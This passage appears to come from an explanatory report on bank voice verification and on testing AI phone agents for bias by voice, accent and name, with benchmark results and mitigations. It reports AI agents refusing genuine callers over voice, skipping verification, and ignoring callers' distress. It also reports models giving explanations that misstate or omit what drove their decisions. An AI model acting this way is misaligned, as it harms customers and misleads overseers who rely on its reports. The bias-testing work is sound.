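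A bank can reduce these failures by updating the voiceprint after calls in which the customer also passes another strong check. If it updated after every accepted call, an impostor who got through once could gradually replace the customer's voice with their own.

Customers can also re-enrol if their voice changes, which doesn't help when the check is against the title on the account. A trans man whose voice has deepened can record his new voice once and then pass the check, without explaining why it changed. Ripley, the BMO customer whose voice no longer matched an old legal name, could have done this before the bank changed the name.

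### The First Direct complaint

The bank still has to decide what happens to a customer who fails a voice check. In *DRN-5929733*, the Financial Ombudsman Service considered a complaint by Mr N, a customer of HSBC's First Direct. He couldn't pass its Voice ID check and believed the system struggled with regional accents. He also said he had never agreed to the bank recording his voice or using it for security.

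The line was poor on that call. After the check failed, the employee tried to ask him questions, but he doubted they were legitimate and didn't answer. The employee then offered to transfer him to a colleague who could verify him another way. He hung up before the transfer and later moved to another bank. When he complained, First Direct said it couldn't deal with the complaint because it hadn't been able to verify him.

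The ombudsman rejected his complaint. She found that the failure appeared to be a single incident, possibly caused by the bad phone line, and that First Direct had been willing to help. She thought it was reasonable for a bank to rely on Voice ID.

Her reasoning about accents is weaker. First Direct had explained to her in confidence how the system works. She concluded that a regional accent shouldn't prevent a match, partly because she expected accent to be one of the features the system analyses. But a system can analyse accents and still make more mistakes with some of them, as Estevez and Ferrer's results show. The decision gives no error rates for different accents. One failed call on a bad line couldn't show whether the system makes more mistakes with Mr N's accent, and he had no way to get the error rates that might.

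The result differs from Miss A's mainly because First Direct offered another way to verify on the same call, whereas Lloyds blocked her account.

### What official guidance requires

US federal guidance is far less favourable to voice than the ombudsman was. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit comparing voices to verify identity. They don't give a separate reason for excluding voice, but their general concerns about biometrics apply well to it. People can obtain someone's biometric characteristics without consent, and ordinary error rates don't account for deliberate impersonation.

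The guidelines in *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) apply to access to government systems. They aren't meant to constrain standards elsewhere, so a private bank may still use voiceprints.

Such a bank could still borrow NIST's rules for other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints. A system must wrongly match no more than 1 impostor in 10,000 in every demographic group, and testers must consider sex and skin tone where these affect performance. The system should refuse fewer than 5% of genuine users. It must use one fixed threshold, since NIST considers it infeasible to vary the threshold by group. It must work alongside a physical device, and every user must have an alternative that doesn't involve biometrics.

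These limits are hard to meet when scores are distributed differently between groups. In the invented example, the bank would have to raise its threshold to 0.67 to let no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors into Group C's accounts. It would then refuse 39% of genuine callers in Group A, 59% in Group B and 10% in Group C. If every group's scores were distributed like Group A's, a threshold of 0.57 would be enough, and the bank would refuse 10% of genuine callers in each group. Correcting one group's scores can therefore mean the bank refuses fewer genuine callers in the others.

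Real systems also fall short. At a threshold that accepted 1% of impostors, which is 100 times NIST's limit, Fair-Gate still refused about 4% of genuine speakers. However, the impostors in that test were unusually hard to tell apart from the real speakers.

### Compared with checking the voice against the record

Unlike a mismatch check, speaker verification tests the right thing, which is whether the caller is the person who enrolled. Suppose every customer of the illustrative bank had enrolled, and its system accepted 1% of impostors and refused 4% of genuine callers. Among a million calls, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 impostors, compared with 400 for the mismatch check. It would also flag 39,960 genuine callers, about 40 for each impostor it caught. A failed match would therefore justify asking for another proof of identity, but not locking the account.

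Margaret would be much better off if the system compared her with her own recorded voice. If she phoned once a month and its error rate for her was average, it would refuse her about once every two years, while the mismatch check would flag her about 11 times a year. But none of the studies above reports how many people fail to match their own voiceprint on nearly every call, so some customers with unusual or changeable voices may not share this advantage.

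The voiceprint is most useful when it matches. In this example, a match cuts the odds of fraud to about a hundredth of what they were, while a voice that merely fits the record cuts them to three fifths. But if one impostor in ten used a voice clone good enough to pass, a match would cut the odds only to about a ninth. Even a match therefore shouldn't replace app approval for Margaret's $3,000 payment.

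## Testing whether an AI agent treats callers differently by voice or name

To test whether its agent reacts to a customer's voice or name, a bank can phone it twice and change only that feature. This is a paired test, and Baugh's calls to landlords worked the same way. If the agent accepts a high-voiced caller as Margaret but refuses a low-voiced caller who gives the same answers, the voice may be the reason.

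One pair of calls proves little, because a language model can respond differently to two identical calls. Meyer and colleagues ran their banking test three times on each agent, and one agent's completion rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs. A bank therefore needs many pairs. It should also repeat some calls unchanged to learn how often the outcome differs by chance.

### Building the calls

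Every call in Margaret's test follows the same script. The caller asks to send $3,000 to a new payee, gives the correct security answers, and phones from the registered number with no recent SIM change. The bank varies the pitch of the voice, the accent, and the name and title on the account, first separately and then together.

Varying one feature at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the bank tests two agents using callers with two accents and two surnames, and the agents refuse genuine callers at these invented rates.

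| Caller's accent | Surname on account | Agent reacting to mismatch | Agent distrusting Nigerian accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Wilson | 2% | 2% |
| American | Okafor | 5% | 2% |
| Nigerian | Wilson | 5% | 5% |
| Nigerian | Okafor | 2% | 5% |

The two agents look identical if the bank tests only the Wilson account. If it averages over the surnames, the first agent seems fair because it refuses 3.5% of callers with each accent. The bank needs all four combinations of accent and surname to see that one agent penalizes a mismatch between them and the other applies a group prior. It also needs all four combinations when it tests high and low voices on accounts for Margaret and Michael. Two pitches, two accents, two titles and two surnames make 16 combinations.

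The caller also has to answer the agent's questions, so the bank can't play one long recording. It can use a set of recorded replies, or a second AI model that plays the caller. *VAmoS Part Deux* warns that such a model may stray from its instructions, so testers should check that it answered the same question the same way in both calls.

The bank should test the complete phone system, because the same model can behave differently in another setup. Baali and Raj ran one version of Llama on their own computers and through a hosted service. It completed 36% of calls without a serious failure on their computers and 20% through the hosted service, where it skipped verification more often.

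### What to record

For each call, the bank should record whether the agent accepted the caller, asked for an extra check, transferred the call to a person or refused. An agent that never refuses Margaret could still ask her for more proof every time she phones, and a count of refusals would not show that.

The agent's tool records are the best source for these outcomes, because a caller can hear the agent promise a payment but can't see whether the agent sent it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, 54.2% of the calls that the simulated caller considered successful failed the benchmark's own checks, which also covered the agent's actions.

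The test also needs fraudulent calls, because otherwise an agent that accepts every caller would get a perfect score. Some of these calls should contain evidence of fraud unrelated to demographics, such as a SIM change the day before or a long delay in reading out a code. In others, the impostor should answer every question correctly. Only half of the impostors should have a voice that fits the customer's record.

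Suppose the agent stops 80% of impostors whose voices don't fit and 70% of those whose voices do. At the illustrative bank, 400 of the 1,000 fraudulent calls show a mismatch, so the agent catches 40 more impostors than it would if it ignored the mismatch. If it also refuses 5% instead of 2% of the 19,980 genuine callers with a mismatch, it turns away about 600 more customers. The bank can then decide whether catching 40 more impostors justifies turning away 600 more customers, or look for another way to catch the 40.

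### How many calls

Suppose an agent refuses 2% of genuine callers whose voices fit the record and 5% of those whose voices don't. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula:

calls per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

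Smaller gaps take many more calls to detect. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,820 calls per group. The fraud comparison needs only about 290 impostors per group to tell 80% from 70%.

The bank would need about 1,170 genuine calls in total, or 73 for each of the 16 combinations. Half of the calls have each accent, and half have a voice that fits the title, so the same calls give both comparisons 585 calls per group. Detecting an effect that occurs only on women's accounts would take twice as many calls. Pairing can reduce the number to about 265 pairs in the best case, where every caller the agent refuses with a fitting voice is also refused with the other voice.

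The formula assumes that the calls are independent, and 585 calls from one low-voiced actor are not. They would show how the agent treats that actor. If two calls from the same voice have outcomes with a correlation of 0.1, the number of calls must be multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × (calls per voice − 1):

| Calls per voice | Voices needed per group | Calls needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 | 585 |
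| 5 | 164 | 819 |
| 39 | 72 | 2,808 |

In *VIBE*, a test of bias in audio models, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) reassigned whole speakers to groups at random 10,000 times and checked how often chance produced a gap as large as the one they had observed. Shuffling individual recordings instead would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

A test with too few calls can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the agent treats callers alike. If the true refusal rate is 2% in both groups, the bank would need about 3,360 calls per group to show that any gap is smaller than one percentage point.

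### What models hear in a voice

A model can identify a caller's sex almost perfectly and still be poor at accents, as Qwen3-Omni was in *The Voice Behind the Words*. In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues tested whether commercial voice systems judge accents by the sound or by the words. Five synthetic voices with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Human listeners chose the right accent in 19 of 25 judgments. GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most 1 of 15 runs for any speaker. It and two of the other three systems mostly named the country in the passage. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right in 13 of 15 runs with the Indian voice but only 2 of 15 with the Nigerian one.

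Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was also less easily misled about age than GPT Realtime 2 when older voices read a child's lines. It estimated an adult age in 19 of 40 runs.

A test that keeps the words the same in every call would miss bias triggered by what a caller says. If Okafor's cousin mentions a holiday in Rome, an agent like these might think he sounds Italian. A bank should therefore add some pairs in which the voice stays the same and the caller's slang or dialect changes.

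### Whether models treat speakers differently

*The Voice Behind the Words* also tested whether speakers got equally good advice. Three models answered 40 questions asked in cloned male and female voices with six accents, giving 2,880 answers in total. Another model rated the answers without information about the speaker. Its ratings didn't differ significantly by accent overall, but answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 142 direct comparisons and lost 192. Women with that accent received the lowest average rating for helpfulness, 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the highest-rated group. Eighteen human raters also preferred answers given to American speakers over those given to Eastern European and Chinese speakers.

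The answers were about equally polite to everyone, so a bank that checked only its agent's tone would have missed the difference. In a separate check, none of the three models identified an Eastern European accent correctly. A bank therefore can't clear its agent by showing that the agent can't name accents. However, each combination of accent and sex had only one voice, so the models may have been reacting to the particular voice or to flaws in the cloning.

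*VIBE* used recordings of real people: 91 actors to compare men and women, and 406 second-language speakers to compare accents. Lin and colleagues gave 12 models open-ended tasks and scored how much the answers differed between groups, from 0 for no difference to 100. The average gap between men and women was 14.0 when the models suggested hobbies for the speaker, but only 1.9 when they assessed job interviews. This fits the earlier evidence from names, in *MortarBench* and elsewhere, that demographics matter more when a model has little other information.

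Lin and colleagues report that the models' refusals to answer hardly differed between groups, with scores of 6.6 or less. Scores this low can still reflect a difference that matters to a bank. For two groups, the score equals the gap in percentage points, so an agent that refused 2% of one group and 5% of the other would score only 3.

Other results suggest that models treat speakers fairly on tasks with a definite answer. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered spoken multiple-choice questions, and the speaker's sex and accent made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80% to 82% of the English questions right in every combination of three accents and two voices. Reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy by up to 6.75 points in some of the Chinese versions. Checking a date of birth against a record is more like answering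 these questions than like suggesting a hobby.

### Stating the caller's age or sex

A model may seem fair only because it has not detected the speaker's demographic group. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, gave eight speech models a recording and asked them to choose between a stereotyped continuation and one that went against the stereotype. Repeating the test with the speaker's age or sex stated in text raised the share of stereotyped choices by an average of 20.1 percentage points for older speakers and 4.7 for women.

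One model, Voxtral, recognised older speakers as older only 13.4% of the time. It chose the stereotype for 48.8% of them from the voice alone, close to an even split, but for 75.7% when given their age. Failure to recognise age from the voice doesn't explain every such increase. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88.1% of older speakers, and its rate of choosing the stereotype still rose from 53.1% to 85.3%.

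A bank's agent usually has access to the customer's title and date of birth, so the version with stated labels may be closer to Margaret's call. The comparison isn't exact, because her record describes the account holder and the labels described the speaker. Still, a bank should test its agent with the full record visible and repeat the test whenever it adds software that estimates callers' ages.

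Previous warnings in a file may influence an agent even more than a name. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models grade call-centre staff from 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that shouldn't affect the grade, such as replacing "Michael" with "Priya". In these tests, mentioned earlier, up to 13% of answers changed on average. Information about the employee's past scores had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of yes-or-no judgments. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

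These models judged staff rather than callers, and the study counted changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether Priya did worse than Michael. But the result for past scores suggests another pair for the bank to test, in which only one record says the customer failed a check last month. If that note makes the agent stricter, one mistaken refusal could lead to more.

### When an agent should react to the sound

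Some sounds should change what an agent does. VoxParity, a benchmark that Mangla published in September 2026, tests whether they do in 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. Each scenario keeps the caller's words fixed and changes the sound so that a different action becomes correct. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems tested could identify the monitor when asked, but three of them still scheduled the disconnection.

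Mangla gave each system the calls as audio and then as exact transcripts, and measured how much higher it scored with audio. He then subtracted the gain for a cascade whose language model reads only a transcript. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, scored about 0.57 when it heard the calls that required a change and 0.32 when it read them, a gain of 0.25. The cascade gained 0.01, leaving a difference of about 0.24. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 did significantly better than the cascade.

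The 28 systems in the study more often reacted too little than too much. They carried out the routine request on 41% of calls that required protection and took an unnecessary protective step on 12% of ordinary calls. The four leading systems went ahead with the routine request on 6% of calls where they had detected panic or gasping, but on 52% of calls where they had detected a quieter sign such as confusion or resignation.

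On emotional calls, hearing the voice improved the leading systems' scores by 0.33 when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but didn't detectably improve them when the rule was left unstated. A bank can therefore tell its agent to slow down if it hears a second voice coaching the caller, without asking it to watch for odd voices in general.

VoxParity deliberately has no scenario in which the correct action depends on the speaker's sex. Mangla explains that models judge gender mostly from what people say, and that automatically guessing gender risks misgendering people. The correct action does depend on age in nine scenarios, including the one with the child who tries to place a bet.

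### Could listening for distress bring demographic bias?

VoxParity rewards an agent for changing its decision when a caller's voice suggests distress or coaching, while the paired test for Margaret penalises it for changing its decision because of pitch. An agent can do well on both, but a developer who trains it to pay more attention to voices may also make it more sensitive to pitch.

Two studies give some reason to worry that an agent will stereotype callers by voice. Holtermann and colleagues found that audio models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender also made more stereotyped choices. The effect varied with pitch across the whole range, so the bank should test several pitches of Margaret's voice instead of one high and one low. Ambilduke and colleagues found that models that were better at tailoring answers to the speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype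 more when nobody had asked them to tailor answers. Each study compared eight models, and neither trained a model to see what would change, so more capable models might simply be both better at noticing gender and more inclined to use it.

Other results suggest that a system can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. In tests by Bartelds and colleagues, the system best at accents was poor at age, and the one best at age was poor at most accents. Mangla found that hearing calls instead of reading them made systems take the routine action less often on calls that needed protection, without making them overreact to ordinary calls.

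That last result can't settle the question, because 298 of VoxParity's 309 scored recordings use the same synthetic voice. An agent that treats low voices on women's accounts as suspicious could score as well as one that doesn't. Age is the more direct risk. A model trained to refuse bets from callers who sound like children might also treat a childlike voice as suspicious on a 45-year-old's bank account.

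Nobody appears to have tested whether training an agent to respond to distress also makes it respond to sex, age or accent. Mangla says that even training on pairs like those in VoxParity is untested. A developer could run a fairly simple experiment by training a copy of an agent on distressed and coached calls, then giving the original and the copy the paired identity test. If the gap between fitting and mismatched voices were larger for the trained copy, the training had a side effect that VoxParity can't detect.

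### Misheard answers

An agent can refuse a customer because it misheard a name, and the customer will take the refusal as suspicion. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested three commercial voice systems on customer-service tasks with accents, noise and interruptions. Accents reduced performance the most, but the effect varied by company. xAI's system performed 38% worse with accents than it did on clear American speech, while Google's was hardly affected.

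An agent can fail to verify a caller even under clear conditions. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), one system based on Qwen3.5 authenticated the caller in 60% of the clean conversations, while GPT Realtime 1.5 did so in 93%. Some failures occurred because the conversation ended early. Among completed conversations, the rates were 73% and 94%.

In the accent test above, an agent that often misheard Nigerian speakers would produce the same pattern as one that treated their accents as suspicious. The bank can tell which happened by checking what the agent entered when it searched for the account. If it entered "Okafor" and the right digits but still refused the caller, mishearing doesn't explain the refusal. If it entered "Oakford", it misheard the name, and asking the caller to spell it may fix the problem. The customer is locked out in both cases, so the bank should report the total gap as well as its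 causes.

### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it refused a caller is a poor substitute for a paired test. When GPT Realtime 2 was given a recording of an Australian voice reading the passage about Italy, it called the accent Italian and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording. Its explanation sounded like evidence, but it had apparently based its answer on the passage's words.

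Explanations can also leave out what a model detected. Mangla had Gemini 3.7 Flash describe how each caller sounded before it acted. On 30 emotional calls where it then took the routine action, the description understated, denied or mislabelled the emotion. For instance, it described an abusive tirade as "frustrated" but "civil". The same model had picked the right emotion from a list on 22 of those 30 calls.

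An agent that refuses Margaret because of her voice might record "unable to verify", much as Citi's reviewers recorded "possible credit abuse". The bank should keep these explanations so it can investigate any that mention the caller's voice. But if the agent accepts the same answers in a higher voice, the bank should trust that result over the agent's explanation.

### Synthetic voices

Most of these experiments used synthetic speech, which makes it easy to keep the words identical, but models may respond differently to a real customer's speech. Mangla cites a study in which ten spoken-dialogue models were 4.5 to 21.9 points less accurate at responding with the right emotion to human recordings than to synthetic ones. In another study he cites, models judged synthetic and human speech in nearly the same way, so the size of the problem probably depends on the task.

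The bigger difficulty for Margaret's test is that the standard voices in speech software tend to sound clearly male or clearly female, unlike the voices of the customers most at risk. A bank should record volunteers whose voices often don't fit their records, including women with low voices, trans customers and people who have had throat surgery. It should play the recordings through a real phone line, which removes some of the detail that a microphone captures.

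### Has anyone tested identity checks?

No published test appears to vary callers' voices, accents and recorded names while an agent decides whether they are the account holder. Several come close:

- *VAmoS Part Deux* includes identity checks and compares calm callers with angry ones.
- Ray and colleagues include tasks that require authentication and vary the caller's accent, but their main results are for whole tasks.
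- *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) asks models to compare voices and tells them to consider features such as accent and gender. Most of the models then described both. There is no customer record for a voice to contradict.

The closest test is the billing test by Baali and Raj. But all the genuine callers in its identity scenarios have the account holder's enrolled voice, so it can't show whether an agent treats some customers worse. Each agent also received only nine calls from genuine customers in those scenarios. An agent that wrongly refuses 5% of customers would have about a 63% chance of refusing none of them in nine calls.

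Baali and Raj compared American and British voices, male and female, in the rest of the billing calls. The success rate for the worst-served group was up to 15.3 percentage points lower than for the reference voice. But each group had fewer than 85 calls and there were 39 such comparisons, so chance could easily produce one gap of that size.

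## Keeping demographic expectations out of an agent's decisions

If a paired test shows that an agent treats Margaret worse because of her low voice, the bank can respond in four ways.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let another system decide | The agent's power to refuse on an impression | Customers need a second way to confirm | The customer has no working phone, or a thief has it |
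| Withhold names or audio | The details that prompt an expectation | The agent can't hear distress | The caller's wording gives the details away |
| Instruct the model | Nothing, because the model still has the details | Almost none | The model may not comply |
| Retrain or edit the model | Part of the tendency itself | Training data, access to the model, some accuracy | Removal is partial, and a new model needs it again |

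Moving the decision elsewhere is the best place to start, because it protects Margaret even if the model stays biased.

### Letting another system decide

In this design the agent only talks to the caller, and a separate verification service decides whether the caller is the customer. The agent passes on the caller's answers and gets back "matched" or "not matched", so it can't tell a thief which answer was wrong. The service applies fixed rules to the answers, the phone number and any approvals, and has no information about how the caller sounds. The agent has no tool for refusing a caller or locking an account.

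Margaret's call would then go like this:

1. The caller gives an account number and answers the security questions. The service reports a match, which is enough for a balance.
2. The caller asks to send $3,000 to a new payee. The bank requires approval for every new payee above $500, so the service sends a request to the app on Margaret's registered phone, showing the amount and the payee.
3. If Margaret approves, the bank sends the money. If nobody approves within ten minutes, the request lapses and the account stays open.
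4. If the app isn't an option, the agent reads out the other routes from a list that is the same for every customer.

The fixed list matters because an agent that can't refuse Margaret could still neglect to tell her about the alternatives. The list might include these:

- **No smartphone:** the bank ends the call and rings the number on file, which can be a landline, provided nobody has changed it recently. A card reader that generates codes also works.
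- **Abroad without roaming:** the customer approves in the app over Wi-Fi or uses the card reader. Either might have spared Miss A her flight home from Jordan.
- **Phone lost abroad:** an employee checks photo ID on a video call, and the bank delays the payment for a day while it alerts the customer by email and post.
- **None of these:** the payment waits for a posted code, but cards and regular bills keep working.

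A thief will claim to have lost the phone, so the alternatives must be about as hard to pass as the app check. A delay can make up for weaker proof, but it makes some genuine customers wait.

Device approval proves only that somebody with Margaret's phone agreed to the payment. Her son may know the passcode, or a fraudster may talk her into approving it. The agent therefore needs one power of its own, to pause a payment when it hears signs of coercion. But the old expectation could affect its decisions again if it "suspects coercion" whenever it hears a low voice on a woman's account. The bank should make the agent choose a sign from a fixed list for each pause, such as a second voice giving answers, and should count pauses in the bank's paired tests.

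A bank that buys one of the live-call fraud detectors McConvey describes should send the detector's score to the verification service instead of the agent, and make sure the caller's estimated sex or age doesn't contribute to that score.

### Withholding names and audio

A bank can also give the deciding model a transcript in which software has replaced the customer's name, title and sex with neutral labels. The verification service still compares the real name with the record.

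Hiding details works better than asking a model to disregard them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. It measured how far each answer moved from the one the same model gave without those details. GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds of a "yes" by about 47. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the average to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions weakened the models' overall preferences for particular groups, but moved individual answers further from those given without the details.

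The model shouldn't do its own redacting. When Christian and Mazor let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of those questions, depending on the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B left them in 65% to 78%.

Even careful redaction leaves demographic clues in what a caller says, such as "my husband usually does this". *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that, in hiring tests, models favoured anonymous applicants in an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those in one from Georgetown or Emory. A phone agent could draw similar conclusions from a caller's slang or the name of a church.

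Removing the audio may also change less than a bank hopes. When Ambilduke and colleagues gave speech models no demographic labels, hearing the speaker instead of reading a transcript raised the share of stereotyped choices by only 4 percentage points for older speakers and 2.1 for women. They conclude that most of the stereotyping comes from the underlying language model. By contrast, *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) found that a family of speech models leaned consistently towards male-oriented answers while their underlying language models did not, and suggests that the component that processes the sound may be the cause. Because these findings conflict, a bank would have to test its own agent with both audio and transcripts.

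A transcript can also introduce errors. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), one speech recogniser got 10.1% of men's words wrong and 6.4% of women's on one set of recordings, but showed almost no gap on another. With the largest of three Whisper models, the accent group with the highest error rate had 5.3 times the rate of the group with the lowest, compared with 3.2 times with the smallest model. The cloned voices in *The Voice Behind the Words* caused fewer problems. Two models got 5.8% to 9.1% of their words wrong across all six accents. Letting callers type account numbers on the keypad avoids some of these errors.

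The greatest loss from relying on a transcript is protection for callers under pressure. In Mangla's tests, the transcript omitted 11 of 13 background sounds and nearly all second voices. The agent that relied on it carried out the routine request on 58% of calls that needed protection, compared with 41% for systems given the audio.

As a compromise, a separate detector could listen to the call and pass the agent only labels from a fixed list, such as "second voice" or "caller sounds frightened". The list should leave out sex, age and accent. On emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule, Mangla found that a text-only model given an accurate description of the voice scored 0.76, while no unaided audio system scored above 0.57. Real detectors make mistakes, so 0.76 is an upper limit.

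### Instructions

A short rule for Margaret's bank could read:

> Use only the verification service's result to decide whether a caller is the customer. Never treat a caller's apparent sex, age or origin, or how well a voice suits a name or title, as evidence of identity. For every caller, pause the payment and follow the coercion procedure if you hear someone coaching them or they sound frightened or confused.

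A betting service would add that the agent must ask anyone who sounds underage to prove their age.

The sentence about coercion will probably work better than the ban on demographic evidence. Stating the rule helped the leading systems on VoxParity's emotional calls, while instructions to disregard something have generally worked poorly.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on mortgages. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They then copied each application and changed only the neighbourhood, replacing it with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Four small open models approved or denied both versions. The table shows how much more often the models denied the original, in percentage points.

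| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. Asking for fair decisions that complied with credit law widened Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

The instructions also made the stated reasons vaguer. Under that fairness instruction, when Qwen denied both versions of an application from a Black neighbourhood in Illinois, it gave "other" as a reason for 68.1% of the originals and 41.7% of the copies, and an applicant can't correct or dispute a reason that vague. These models are far weaker than those a bank would use in late 2026, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the models' own chat formats, which may have made the instructions less effective.

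Stronger models have failed in a similar way. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. But when they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, the bias returned, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. In one test, Claude changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's demographic details changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned those details.

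Other tests give mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026), which covers financial guidance in India, reports that asking for a fair and unbiased response helped many models but made some worse. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models marked down informal English despite instructions not to.

None of these experiments involved identity checks. The rule takes almost no effort to add, so a bank should include it, but the bank should also run its paired test on the full instructions the agent will use, with and without the rule.

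### Training on paired calls

A developer can turn the paired test into training material. The two cases in each pair have the same answers and the same correct decision but differ in voice, name or title, and training rewards the model for deciding both correctly. Like the test, the training needs to include impostors as well as genuine customers. It should also include coached calls, where what the agent hears ought to change what it does.

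*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses this approach for text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The paper finds that training a model this way only to follow instructions preserves existing bias. Its method adjusts the ratings to make the expected rating the same for both versions of a prompt. The training set has about 2,500 pairs, labelled by whether the demographic detail should affect the answer. The method made answers more consistent without making them worse. Nobody appears to have tried it on phone agents.

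### Removing sex or race from a model's internal signals

As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about women and over texts about men. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the numbers that tracks gender. They then moved every list to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction:

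new list = old list − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose a list has two numbers, and the first averages 3 for women and 1 for men. The edit changes both (3, 5) and (1, 5) to (2, 5), so the model can no longer use the first number to distinguish women from men.

In four open models, this edit reduced the hiring gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, in the same realistic settings where instructions had failed. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the directions came from names and explicit labels. Scores on a standard general-knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 points, for Mistral Small, and 3.7 points, for Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, so the results don't show whether the edit would work for age or a Nigerian accent. A bank can't make this edit to a model it rents through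 a vendor's interface.

It can be hard to remove one characteristic from a model without disturbing another. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) edited three small models that adapted film recommendations to hints about the user. On Qwen3-8B, removing the internal direction that represents a characteristic changed the recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as asking the model to ignore it. In Mistral, removing gender cut gender-typed recommendations by 17 percentage points and left race-typed ones almost unchanged. But when they removed race from Qwen3-8B, age-typed recommendations fell almost as much as race-typed ones. In a phone agent, removing information about the caller's sex might also remove signs of fear, but nobody appears to have tested this.

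These edits need examples with known demographics, which a bank may not have. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to use people's written profiles instead. With Llama 3.1 8B, its best method for display names cut the gap between groups from 4.5 to 1.5 points on one question-and-answer site but only from 6.0 to 5.4 on another.

### Making a speech model deaf to gender

Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, tried to remove information about gender from the encoder, the part of a speech model that turns sound into numbers. They attached a small classifier that guesses the speaker's gender, then trained the classifier to guess correctly and the encoder to make those guesses fail. They also trained the model on ordinary audio tasks so that it wouldn't lose other skills.

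After training on about 1,000 examples, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at naming gender fell from 99.9% to 54.5%, and its score on a general audio test fell from 75.0% to 71.3%. Its word choices also became less stereotyped. The odds of choosing the male-typed word were about 1.27 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's before training, and about 1.11 times as high after. Shifting every voice to the same pitch did worse, with gender accuracy at 66.2% and the audio score at 69.3%.

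However, Qwen3-Omni reached 54.5% accuracy by calling 95.5% of speakers female. An agent that did this and also read the customer's title, such as Mr. or Ms., would find a mismatch on almost every man's account. Another model, Nemotron, declined to answer more often, but 80.8% of the answers it gave were still right. A bank that uses this method should also withhold the customer's title from the agent.

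Al Ali and colleagues then tried to produce a model that could recognise gender but would use it only when asked. More than 80% of the resulting versions of Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron were more biased than the originals. The researchers blame their training data, which rewarded short, confident answers.

### When an encoder mixes meaning with voice

A caller can also get worse service because the encoder doesn't fully separate what they say from how they sound. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) call this entanglement in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They used speech software to produce each of 120 sentences in 24 voices and 10 speaking styles, for a total of 28,800 recordings. The voices covered two genders, three age groups and four accents.

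They tested two commercial systems, with 11,520 trials each, by asking questions about what the speaker had said.

| | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, American accent | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Correct answers, Indian accent | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Correct answers, Spanish accent | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Correct answers, Mandarin accent | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Largest gap between age groups | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
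| Speaking style recognised, female voices | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Speaking style recognised, male voices | 65.2% | 67.9% |

Both systems made about 1.9 times as many mistakes with the Mandarin accent as with the American one. The last two rows suggest that an agent listening for fear might miss it more often in men. Changing only the voice altered the systems' responses about a fifth as much as changing the sentence did.

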